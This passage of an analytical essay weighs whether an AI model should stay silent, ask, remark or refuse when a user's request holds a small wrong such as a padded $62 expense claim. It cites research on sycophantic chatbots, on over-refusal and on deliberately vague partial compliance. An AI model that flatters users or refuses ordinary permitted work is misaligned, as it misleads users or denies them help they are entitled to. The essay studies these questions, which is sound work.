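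The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common padding is. The table shows the same assistant at different firms.

| Padded claims per 1,000 | Correct remarks | Mistaken remarks (approximate) | Share of remarks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 30 | 24 | 48 | 33% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |

The remarks are therefore least reliable at the most honest firms, where staff have the best reason to be offended by them.

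Some mistaken suspicions would do little harm. The friend might also be a client, or the firm might pay for any dinner on a trip, and the employee could explain this in one sentence. It would be worse if her manager later read the chat and saw the suspicion but not the explanation.

Mistakes may also fall mainly on certain people. *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven programs meant to detect AI-written text. On average, they wrongly flagged 61% of human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth-graders. An assistant that inferred cheating from a student's style could make the same error, and an average false-alarm rate of 5% would not show which students it wrongly flagged most often.

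The problem is smaller when the user states the wrongdoing outright. The employee wrote that the dinner was "with a friend, not a client", so the assistant only needs to compare her message with the label. If it speaks up only when a user's own words contradict the claim, it might catch just 20% of the padded claims but misread only one honest request in 1,000. That would mean six correct remarks and about one mistaken one.

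It would let the other 24 padded claims through. But in most of those cases it would see no sign of a problem, and users can't take its silence as approval of something they never told it about. If the main worry is tacit approval, an assistant can avoid most false accusations without giving up much.

### Resenting the critic

A correct remark can also backfire. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom is threatened want to restore it, often by doing what they were told not to do. Pennebaker and Sanders tested this in *American Graffiti* (1976) by hanging signs in university toilets. Some signs forbade writing on the walls "under any circumstances", and others politely asked people not to. Each carried the name of either a senior security official or a more junior one. The stern signs from the senior official attracted the most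 graffiti.

People can resent a moral critic who hasn't said anything. Minson and Monin (2012), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, asked meat eaters what words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% offered negative ones. Those who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior gave more negative words. In a second study, meat eaters rated vegetarians less favourably if they had first thought about how vegetarians would judge them. So even a polite refusal without a lecture might annoy someone who feels judged by it.

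The resentment seems to come mainly from people with something to defend. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (2008), Monin, Sawyer and Marquez found that participants who had gone along with a racist task disliked someone who refused to do it, while those who had only observed did not. By the same logic, an employee who meant to pad her claim would dislike an assistant's remark about it more than an accountant reading over her shoulder would.

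It is unclear how much of this applies to a machine. An assistant doesn't claim expenses, so it gives up nothing by being honest, and its honesty doesn't make the employee look worse by comparison. That might lead her to shrug off its remark, or to find it more irritating.

Users penalise models that refuse on moral grounds. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. Ethical refusals won significantly less often than ordinary answers, and less often than refusals for technical reasons. The penalty was smaller for highly sensitive prompts, such as those involving illegal content, so it probably wouldn't be reduced for a refusal over something as minor as a $62 dinner.

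Disagreement can also make a chatbot seem biased. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Participants in the experiments considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and chatbots that challenged them highly biased. The employee may likewise dismiss the assistant's remark as prejudice, although whether a friend is a client is a much more factual question than gun control.

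These reactions depend partly on wording. In one comparison, a direct chatbot provoked more reactance than a polite one and left people less willing to change their behaviour. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans in which a chatbot challenged people's political views but also hedged, paraphrased and asked questions. Talking to it made their views less extreme.

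A remark can also work even if it causes resentment. In the experiment by Czopp and colleagues, people whose partner objected liked that partner less but gave fewer stereotyped answers afterwards. Most research on chatbots measures what people enjoy, prefer or intend to do, so it can't show whether annoyed users would pad fewer claims or more. The graffiti experiment measured what people did, and its results suggest that a stern prohibition from a powerful institution is the riskiest choice.

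### By what right

Even if the remark is correct and the employee doesn't mind the tone, she could still ask what business it is of a software company. People who answer an accurate criticism with "Who are you to talk?" are denying that the critic has standing, meaning the right to make it. Hypocrites are the usual example of critics who lack it.

An assistant can't be a hypocrite about expenses, but it may lack standing for a more basic reason. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* that chatbots imitate human language without the moral and rational capacities that genuine respect between people requires, although users often treat them as moral agents anyway. If so, an assistant can't blame the employee. This is a good objection to an assistant expressing disappointment in her, but a poor one to it pointing out that the label doesn't match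 her message, because giving useful information doesn't require standing.

A related complaint is that speaking up is paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people for their own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good gives others "good reasons for remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him", but is never enough to justify compelling him. By that standard, a remark is much easier to justify than a refusal. The dinner also isn't purely private, since the firm loses $62. The complaint is stronger when an assistant comments on a user's diet, or on the gushing thank-you note for the overcooked lamb.

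Mill also worried that prevailing opinion could stifle people as effectively as the law. A friend who criticizes the employee is one voice among many, but a popular assistant that makes the same remark to millions of users comes closer to what Mill feared.

Speaking up raises the question of whose morality the assistant would apply. *What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (Peterson, 2024) examined the judgements that models already make. Six models, chosen in June 2024, received statements of intention, such as a plan to campaign for a particular politician. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the six, scored each reply as praise, criticism or neither. Criticism included mild suggestions that the user might reconsider, so it covered replies much like a remark about the dinner.

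When users announced plans to support or oppose a news source, most of the models took a side in more than 70% of their replies, but Claude 3 Sonnet did so in only 35%. For most models, a source's trustworthiness predicted praise better than its political leaning did.

Peterson also sent the models 2,016 statements about everyday conduct, from lying to a partner to helping old people. The models' praise and criticism largely matched the moral ratings that 234 people had given in an earlier survey (correlations of 0.65 to 0.81). But this match required the models to judge users often, and even Claude 3 Sonnet did. Peterson calls this a "reticence-alignment tradeoff", because a model that keeps its opinions to itself can't also respond to users' plans as most people would.

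Part of the tradeoff follows from how Peterson measured agreement. A model that never took a side would score zero for every action, so its scores couldn't correlate with anyone's ratings, even if it would have given sound answers when asked. A practical difficulty remains because nobody has a clear rule for separating moral questions from political or personal ones. When a user wrote about being overwhelmed and deciding to "be a feminist", Claude 3 Sonnet said it had no strong opinion on feminism, but then treated it as a symptom by suggesting meditation or counselling.

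Agreement with 234 people also doesn't give a company much authority over everyone else. Peterson gave GPT-4o one prompt in several languages, about a decision to leave a wife who was "emotionally incapable of love". The English and French replies treated the decision as final, while the Arabic, Chinese and Russian replies suggested it might change. One prompt is weak evidence, but an expense claim could raise the same problem, since firms and countries differ in what they tolerate.

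Peterson sees no universally agreed way to represent a society's values inside AI companies, and warns that undemocratic leaders could use regulation to suppress dissent instead.

AI models' moral judgements may be inconsistent. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier, one of the researchers, warns that models' answers can seem compelling without being sound. Maier also mentions a study in which people rated models' advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than an expert ethicist's. Users may therefore trust an assistant's remark more than they should.

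The usual reply is that silence also conveys a stance. If users take silent help as approval, the developer influences them whether or not its assistant comments, so it can't avoid the question of authority by keeping the assistant silent. Peterson's results add to this reply, since a user used to hearing "That's great!" about other plans might well notice when an assistant responds to one without enthusiasm.

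However, this reply depends on the argument about tacit approval, so it works only for users who take the assistant's silence as approval. It also shows at most that speaking up and staying silent both need a justification, and leaves open whether one needs a stronger justification than the other.

The reply is simpler for the expense claim, because the rule is the employer's. The firm decided not to pay for private dinners, and the assistant would be reminding the employee of that decision without adding the developer's moral views. The same goes for a university's rules on copying or Netflix's terms on sharing. The developer still chooses which rules its assistant mentions. Where no rule exists, as with a polite lie to a host, the assistant would have to rely on the developer's view of right and wrong, which is a good reason for it to say less.

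### Less candour, and other tools

Even users who accept that an assistant may comment on their conduct might prefer one that doesn't. Hall and Hart (2026) ask in *Does AI encourage lax thinking* whether this is the fault of the technology or of people's own wish to hear that they are right. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the research, describes an experiment with 438 people. Each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model without special instructions.

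People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thoughts in more depth. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating one.

The experiment didn't measure whether people who felt they had learned something made better decisions. Lee points out that each person had only one conversation, and a chatbot that challenges people might earn their trust over several months. A remark about one label is also a much milder challenge than disagreement about a relationship, so it should reduce enjoyment less.

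Users' preferences can still affect how developers train assistants. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to Lee's summary of the company's explanation, one cause was that OpenAI had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it and it keeps them engaged.

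Making a model less agreeable is easier than selling the result. Lee reports a test by De la Rosa and Madisetti at Georgia Tech, who ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusions. An instruction not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user led to 73.8% fewer replies that affirmed the delusions.

People may prefer flattery without knowing how it affects them, though. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering models even when the advice was bad, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University that users know models flatter them, but not that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

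Even if some users leave, the firms can still be better off than if the assistant had stayed silent. In the example with 30 padded claims, the assistant makes 24 correct remarks. If a quarter of these persuade the employee to drop the dinner, they prevent six padded claims. If ten of the 30 people who pad switch to an assistant that never comments, 20 remain, and the remarks prevent four claims (20 × 80% × 25%) instead of six.

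This changes if the rival assistant does more than stay silent. If it suggests a plausible client's name for the Tuesday dinner, it could encourage padding that would not otherwise have happened. Honest users might also leave after one of the 48 mistaken remarks and lose a tool they liked, with no benefit to anyone.

Employees can't always switch assistants. When a firm pays for the assistant, it can choose one that comments on expenses and tell staff to use it for their claims. The firm's interests differ from those of Hall and Hart's participants because the firm loses the money. The pressure to please users is stronger in apps that people choose for themselves, as students mostly do.

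People who keep using the assistant may become less frank. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves, and tried less hard to make a good impression, than those who believed a person did. *AI-Human Relationship Experiences* (Rad, 2026) cites research suggesting that people tell chatbots about negative topics more readily because chatbots never "reject" them. An assistant that comments on users' conduct might lose this advantage, but that is a guess, because both sources compare machines with people and neither compares critical machines with uncritical ones.

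If the employee stops mentioning the friend, the assistant can't make its remark, but its silence no longer encourages her either.

Worse, people might stop talking to the assistant about their mistakes. Someone who has claimed a private dinner as a work expense might want to ask how to pay the money back without getting into trouble. If the assistant reproached her for the last thing she mentioned, she may not ask.

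### Remarks that nobody reads

An assistant that comments too often could also teach people to ignore it. People pay less attention to things they see repeatedly, and they stop trusting an alarm that is usually false. Researchers call the result warning fatigue or, in hospitals, alert fatigue.

Hospital software warns doctors about dangerous doses and combinations of drugs. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a review of earlier research, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Overriding is often the right decision, because many alerts don't matter for the particular patient. But a doctor who has rightly dismissed forty alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it.

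*Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that each additional reminder during a patient's visit made the clinician 30% less likely to accept one. Repeated reminders also made acceptance less likely. But clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, which suggests that the number of alerts and their repetition reduce acceptance more than familiarity does.

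Computer security research suggests that people pay less attention to warnings as they become familiar. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) found that people's brain responses to the same warnings declined over five days. In a three-week field experiment, people also heeded warnings about phone app permissions less over time, though the decline was slower when the warnings kept changing their appearance. An assistant can easily vary its wording, so this may be less of a problem for its remarks than for a standard pop-up.

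People do heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious websites and about a tenth of Firefox's. Warnings that a connection might not be secure are often false alarms, and users clicked past 70% of these in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. The difference between the browsers suggests that a warning's design, as well as its accuracy, affects whether people heed it.

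Expense claims alone would probably not cause much fatigue. At the rates in the earlier example, the assistant remarks on about 72 of every 1,000 requests, so an employee who files two reports a month would see a remark roughly every seven months. But people use the assistant for many other things. If she sends it 20 requests a day and it wrongly flags 5% of them, she will get an average of one mistaken remark every working day.

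If an assistant comments on minor wrongs as well as grave ones, its silence is less misleading, but users may tire of the remarks. The employee might then skim past a warning about a forged invoice for $62,000 because it looks like the last dozen comments about dinners.

Where the assistant puts its comment may also matter. A browser warning blocks the page until the user responds, but someone who asks an assistant for an expense report can copy the finished table and close the window without reading a sentence below it.

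## Choosing between silence, a remark and refusal

An assistant that has noticed the private dinner in the employee's expense report has several possible replies between helping silently and refusing. These replies differ in how clearly they show that the assistant objects to the claim, and most still give the employee a finished report.

### Replies between silence and refusal

| Reply | Example | What it conveys about the claim |
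|---|---|---|
| Help with the honest version | "I've moved Tuesday's dinner to personal spending, so the total is $62 lower." | The label was wrong, and she presumably wants it right |
| Factual note | "Firms that pay for client meals usually don't pay for private ones." | Other people would object |
| Question | "Should Tuesday still be a client meal, given that you were with a friend?" | Something may be wrong, but she may have an explanation |
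| Partial help | "I've sorted everything else and left Tuesday's category blank." | The assistant has reservations, but she has to guess why |
| Refusal | "I can't list Tuesday's dinner as a client meal, because it wasn't one." | The label is unacceptable |

Helping with the honest version works only if the assistant tells the user what it changed. If it moved the dinner without telling her, she might think the lower total was a mistake and put the dinner back.

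A factual note that mentions only consequences can be misread. The assistant might mean "Accounts may ask for the client's name" as a warning, but she could take it as advice to have a name ready. Wang and colleagues scored these separately in replies to criminal requests, giving one point for warning of consequences and another for suggesting a better course, so a reply could earn the first without the second. For the dinner, it is safer to mention the rule than the risk of getting caught.

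Unlike the question Jackson and Williams's robot asked, the one in the table doesn't imply that the assistant is willing to go ahead, and the answer could stop the claim. The question is somewhat less effective if the report below it already lists the dinner as a client meal.

Users dislike partial help less than other refusals, but the kind they like best doesn't tell them that the assistant objects. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to each rate eight replies to requests, while imagining that they had an innocent or a malicious motive. Some replies helped fully, while others refused flatly, refused with an explanation, or declined and suggested something related. Others, which the researchers call partial compliance, looked cooperative but were deliberately vague and never mentioned declining anything. Every kind of refusal lowered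 ratings compared with full help, but partial compliance lowered them less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

For the expense claim, partial compliance might mean that the assistant gives a few general tips on sorting receipts and doesn't mention Tuesday. The employee would end up with a worse report than if the assistant had helped fully without comment, and would learn no more about whether anyone objects.

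Zheng and colleagues also found that the kind of reply people saw strongly predicted which replies they considered ethically appropriate, even after accounting for the motive they imagined. This may mean that an assistant's behaviour shapes its users' standards, which the argument about silence depends on. But people were judging the assistant's conduct, not their own, and they may have called a reply appropriate simply because they liked it.

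### When a remark is worth making

Suppose for now that the assistant chooses only between silent help and a remark. The choice depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the wrong is real;
- *B*, the benefit of a remark if the wrong is real, including any norm it protects;
- *T*, the cost of a remark that is correct, such as the user's irritation;
- *F*, the cost of a remark that is mistaken, such as the offence to an honest user.

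Compared with silence, a remark gains *B* − *T* if the wrong is real and loses *F* if it isn't. It does more good than harm on average when

*p*(*B* − *T*) > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* ÷ (*B* − *T* + *F*).

This holds only if *B* is greater than *T*. Otherwise even a correct remark does no good overall, and the assistant should say nothing, however sure it is.

Let *B* be 5, *T* be 1 and *F* be 2. The threshold is then 2 ÷ 6, or one third. The employee has said she ate with a friend, so *p* is about 0.95, allowing for a small chance that her firm pays for any dinner on a trip. This is above the threshold, so the assistant should speak. If she had said nothing and the report just contained a large restaurant bill, *p* might be 0.1 and the assistant should stay silent. In the earlier false-alarm example, about a third of the remarks were correct, so the assistant would roughly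 break even.

If *B* is only 2, the threshold rises to two thirds. The dinner still calls for a remark, but many less certain cases no longer do.

All these values are illustrative, and *B* is the least known. One part of *B* is the firm's $62 multiplied by the chance that a remark changes the employee's mind. The other is any harm that her assistant's silence would have done to her beliefs about her colleagues and to the norm at her firm. Someone who rejects the argument about tacit approval would set this second part at zero.

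The rule also assumes that the assistant is free to choose, unlike a tax adviser with a legal duty to tell a client about an error. And it treats each remark separately, although every extra remark makes users a little more likely to skip the next one. A developer could allow for this effect by raising both *T* and *F*.

We can compare other replies the same way. An honest user will probably mind a question less than a plain remark, but a dishonest user can brush off a question more easily. Refusing the line keeps the assistant from preparing a false claim, but it loses more goodwill and denies an honest user help she was entitled to. The table illustrates these differences with invented numbers. The last three columns show the average gain over silence.

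| Reply | *B* | *T* | *F* | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.25 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 2.83 |
| Plain remark | 5 | 1 | 2 | −1.40 | −0.50 | 3.70 |
| Refusal of the line | 6 | 3 | 8 | −6.90 | −5.25 | 2.45 |

With these numbers, silence is best for the large bill, a question is best when there is a one-in-four chance of a problem, and a plain remark is best for the stated private dinner. Refusing that line would be better than silence but not better than the remark.

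This changes if the employee reads the remark and answers, "Leave it as client." A second remark would tell her nothing new, so it would no longer be worth making. Her intention is now clear, so *p* is close to 1, and refusing the line is worth about 3. OpenAI's rules also lead to a remark first and a refusal if she insists.

### What one machine's remarks achieved

The best available clue to the size of *B* comes from Twitter. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week experiment on 219,052 users who had each drafted at least one offensive reply. Half of them saw a prompt that displayed the draft and asked whether they wanted to review it before posting. The other half posted without interruption. The experiment is a rare comparison between a machine's objection and its silence, and it also measured what people did afterwards.

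Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of the revisions, only 37% were less offensive than the original, and 3% were more offensive. In many of the others, the user had changed nothing important or had put asterisks in a swear word. Altogether, about 17% of prompts led to a cancelled or milder reply.

Over the six weeks, users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the others, with no significant change in their total number of replies. They were also 4.3% less likely to draft a second offensive reply, so the effect outlasted the first prompt. But it weakened with repetition. Users cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at later ones.

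The behaviour of people outside the experiment also changed slightly. Of their responses to these replies, 2.9% were offensive if the user was in the prompted group, compared with 3.1% otherwise. This resembles the spread described in the fifth premise, although here an objection improved behaviour and the results were public.

If a remark about a private dinner had the same success rate as a prompt, it would stop about one false claim in six and save the firm an average of $10.50 each time. The true figure could be higher or lower. Many people post insults in anger, and a pause may be enough to calm them, while an employee who pads a claim has already had the journey home to think about it. Twitter's prompt was also harder to miss than a sentence below a finished table. The experiment can't show whether silent help encourages people, because no assistant had helped to write the insults.

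### Matching the wording to the wrong

A remark can also be too harsh or too mild. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, showed 58 people videos of the robot Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint or to check the absent student's wallet for money. To either request, the robot replied in some videos with a question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", and in others with a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"

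Participants thought the rebuke was far too harsh for the hint, and this was the only combination that clearly made them like the robot less. There was weak evidence that they found the question too mild for the wallet. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to prefer a response that is too gentle to one that is too harsh, but warn that a very polite refusal of a serious wrong might imply approval.

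Their own results give that warning little support. Participants' judgments of how permissible it would be for the robot to obey depended on the request, not on the robot's reply. The mild question therefore seems to have protected the norm as well as the rebuke did, unless neither had any effect. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it had no group that saw the robot say nothing.

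The dinner is closer to the hint than to the wallet, so "Are you sure this should be a client meal?" is a better reply than "This is fraud." Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, offer a way to calculate the difference. In their model, a reply has moral value if the seriousness it conveys is closer to the truth than what the observer already believed. Say that padding a claim rates 3 out of 10 for seriousness and the employee thinks it rates 1. The values (again with invented numbers) are:

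- a remark that conveys a 3: |3 − 1| − |3 − 3| = 2
- an accusation of fraud that conveys a 9: |3 − 1| − |3 − 9| = −4
- a silence that conveys a 0: |3 − 1| − |3 − 0| = −1

By this measure, a gross exaggeration does more harm than tacit approval. The model then subtracts the embarrassment a reply causes in front of each observer. This embarrassment is small in a private chat, unless the employee's manager reads the chat later.

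Wen and Williams call their model naive and list many things it leaves out. It omits the victim, who might welcome the objection or prefer to raise it personally. It treats all shame as harmful, though some Confucian thinkers consider shame part of moral growth. It also assumes the true seriousness of a wrong is known, though cultures and individuals disagree about it.

The style of an objection matters as well as its severity. In *What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024), 31 students played a worker who makes improper requests to a robot while a teammate called Sam is out of the room. *We Don't Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues) repeated the experiment with 200 people who watched it on video. The worker asked the robot to give out Sam's payment code, falsify the team's time or agree that Sam was unqualified, or proposed a harmless prank. The robot answered in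 one of four styles, which participants rated from 1 to 7. In the last column, 4 means the tone matched the offence and lower numbers mean it was too polite.

| Style | Part of the reply | Likely to be effective | Appropriate | Fit with the offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "No, that is absolutely wrong." | 5.17 | 5.76 | 3.75 |
| Formal | "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.13 | 6.14 | 2.90 |
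| Chummy | "Hey friend, I see you might be getting impatient" | 4.63 | 5.24 | 3.39 |
| Vague | "What a thing to say." | 4.05 | 5.14 | 3.35 |

Participants preferred the two direct styles to the two indirect ones. They considered the formal reply the most appropriate, though too polite for the offence. One participant complained that some of the robot's answers "didn't even give a yes or no". Mott and colleagues conclude that a robot should be harsher about worse offences but should always be direct. For the dinner, that favours "Tuesday's dinner wasn't with a client, so it shouldn't go down as a client meal" over "Somebody had a fun Tuesday!"

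Participants also had concerns that no wording would fix. About 20 asked about the data the robot collected or who would see it, and some wanted to know whether it would report people to their supervisors. An employee who uses an AI assistant through her firm's account might ask the same questions.

The robot experiments collected opinions, nearly all from onlookers, and did not measure how anyone behaved afterward. A reply that seems effective to an onlooker might still fail with the person who wants the $62. The robot also never did what the worker asked, so the ratings don't show how people would react to an objection that comes with a finished report.

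A direct objection can still be friendly. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people pairs of replies to Reddit posts about personal disputes. Both replies told the poster they were in the wrong, but one was a rewrite of the other that did more to acknowledge the poster's point of view. When a person had written the original, participants rated the rewrite 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to it. When an AI model had written the original, the gain was only 0.13 points, probably because the models' replies were already considerate. These are stated preferences too, so they don't show whether the posters would have behaved better.

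The result is compatible with the robot experiments, because the considerate replies still gave a clear verdict and the robot's vague ones did not. But a developer can't get the same effect just by telling a model to be more considerate. Isley and colleagues compared models' verdicts on disputes told from the user's side with those on neutral accounts of the same disputes. On their scale, 0.5 means the user's side of the story made no difference, and higher scores mean it swayed the model. An instruction to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56. When the model wrote its answer first and then improved the tone, it scored 0.48. An assistant should therefore decide whether the label is false before it considers how to say so.

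*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes what can happen when an assistant tries too hard to be agreeable. In one example, a user says a single vase doesn't matter because stores are rich, and the assistant concedes that "it may not matter much" before recommending responsible behaviour. The concession undoes most of the objection. The opposite fault is to repeat a refusal word for word, whatever the user says. When the employee protests that it's only sixty-two dollars, the assistant can agree that the sum is small and add that the label is still false.

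### Five small wrongs

The table applies the rule to several requests, with *T* set to 1 and *F* set to 2 for all of them. The values of *p* and *B* are guesses.

| Request | *p* | *B* | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense report with a stated private dinner | 0.95 | 5 | 0.33 | Remark |
| Graded essay with an uncredited paragraph from a website | 0.9 | 6 | 0.29 | Remark |
| Birthday toast with the same paragraph | 0.05 | 1 | None | Silence |
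| Message giving a streaming password to a brother in another city | 0.8 | 2 | 0.67 | Remark, narrowly |
| Thank-you note praising dry lamb | 0.1 | 1 | None | Silence |

Suppose a student has pasted someone else's paragraph into an essay and asked the assistant to make it match the rest. A remark is very useful here because the student can still fix the problem before anyone grades the work. The assistant doesn't need to know the student's record or the likely penalty. It can offer an honest version and say, "I've left this paragraph as a quotation, so you can add the source."

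Nobody expects references in a birthday toast, and the guests gain or lose nothing by not knowing where a paragraph came from. Even if somebody could find a wrong in it, pointing it out would achieve less than the irritation it caused. (A toast that borrows the best jokes of another guest is a different matter.)

Whether to remark on the shared password is a close call. The subscriber might already pay for an extra member, which is why *p* isn't higher. If she doesn't, she has probably heard about the rule. The average gain from a remark is only 0.4. A factual note would suit this case: "Netflix limits an account to one household, but in many countries you can add him for a fee." The note would be useful even if she doesn't care about the rule, since Netflix may block her brother.

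In the dinner case, *p* mostly reflects doubt about the facts, while in the lamb case the facts are clear and the doubt is whether a polite untruth is wrong at all. If the host had asked whether to serve the lamb at a wedding, *p* might be 0.5 and *B* might be 5, which would be enough for a remark. The assistant could suggest that the user thank the host for the evening and mention that the lamb was a little dry.

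### Where autonomy and intervention still conflict

People who care most about users' autonomy and people who want assistants to intervene could both accept the rule but put different numbers into it. Someone who thinks a false accusation is a serious insult might set *F* at 5, which raises the threshold for the password to 0.83, so the assistant says nothing. Someone who thinks small breaches weaken respect for rules might set *B* at 4, which lowers the threshold to 0.4. But even with the first person's numbers, the assistant should make a remark about the dinner the user said was private.

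Other disagreements are about principle. A defender of autonomy might argue that an employee who asks for a corrected total has decided what the conversation is about, and that uninvited moral comment is disrespectful even when it does some good. A defender of intervention would answer that she can't waive her employer's objection, since the employer is paying for the dinner and has no part in the conversation.

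*Blind Refusal* gives the defender of autonomy another argument, that assistants are poor judges of which rules deserve obedience. The models in the study usually declined to help people get around bad rules, though they helped even less often (4%) when the rule was good. Making a model more permissive doesn't solve this, because Grok 4, which helped most often with bad rules (58%), also helped people evade a third of the good ones. The paper also warns that if people ask assistants about such rules instead of asking in public forums, the shared stock of advice will stop growing.

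This is a strong case against refusing too readily, but a much weaker one against making a remark. If the firm's expense policy is unfair, an employee who is told that the label is false can still decide to break the rule or complain about it.

The two sides disagree most sharply when she has heard the remark and told the assistant to leave the label alone. The defender of autonomy thinks the assistant should comply, because she will submit the claim and answer for it. The defender of intervention thinks it should leave out the line, because including it would mean knowingly preparing a false statement for her to send. The rule can't settle this, because the benefit of refusing depends on how much the assistant's own part in the claim matters, and the two sides disagree about that.

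They would also disagree about whether users should be able to switch remarks off. Allowing this would respect the wishes of people who find the remarks patronising, but the employees who pad the most claims would have the most reason to switch them off.
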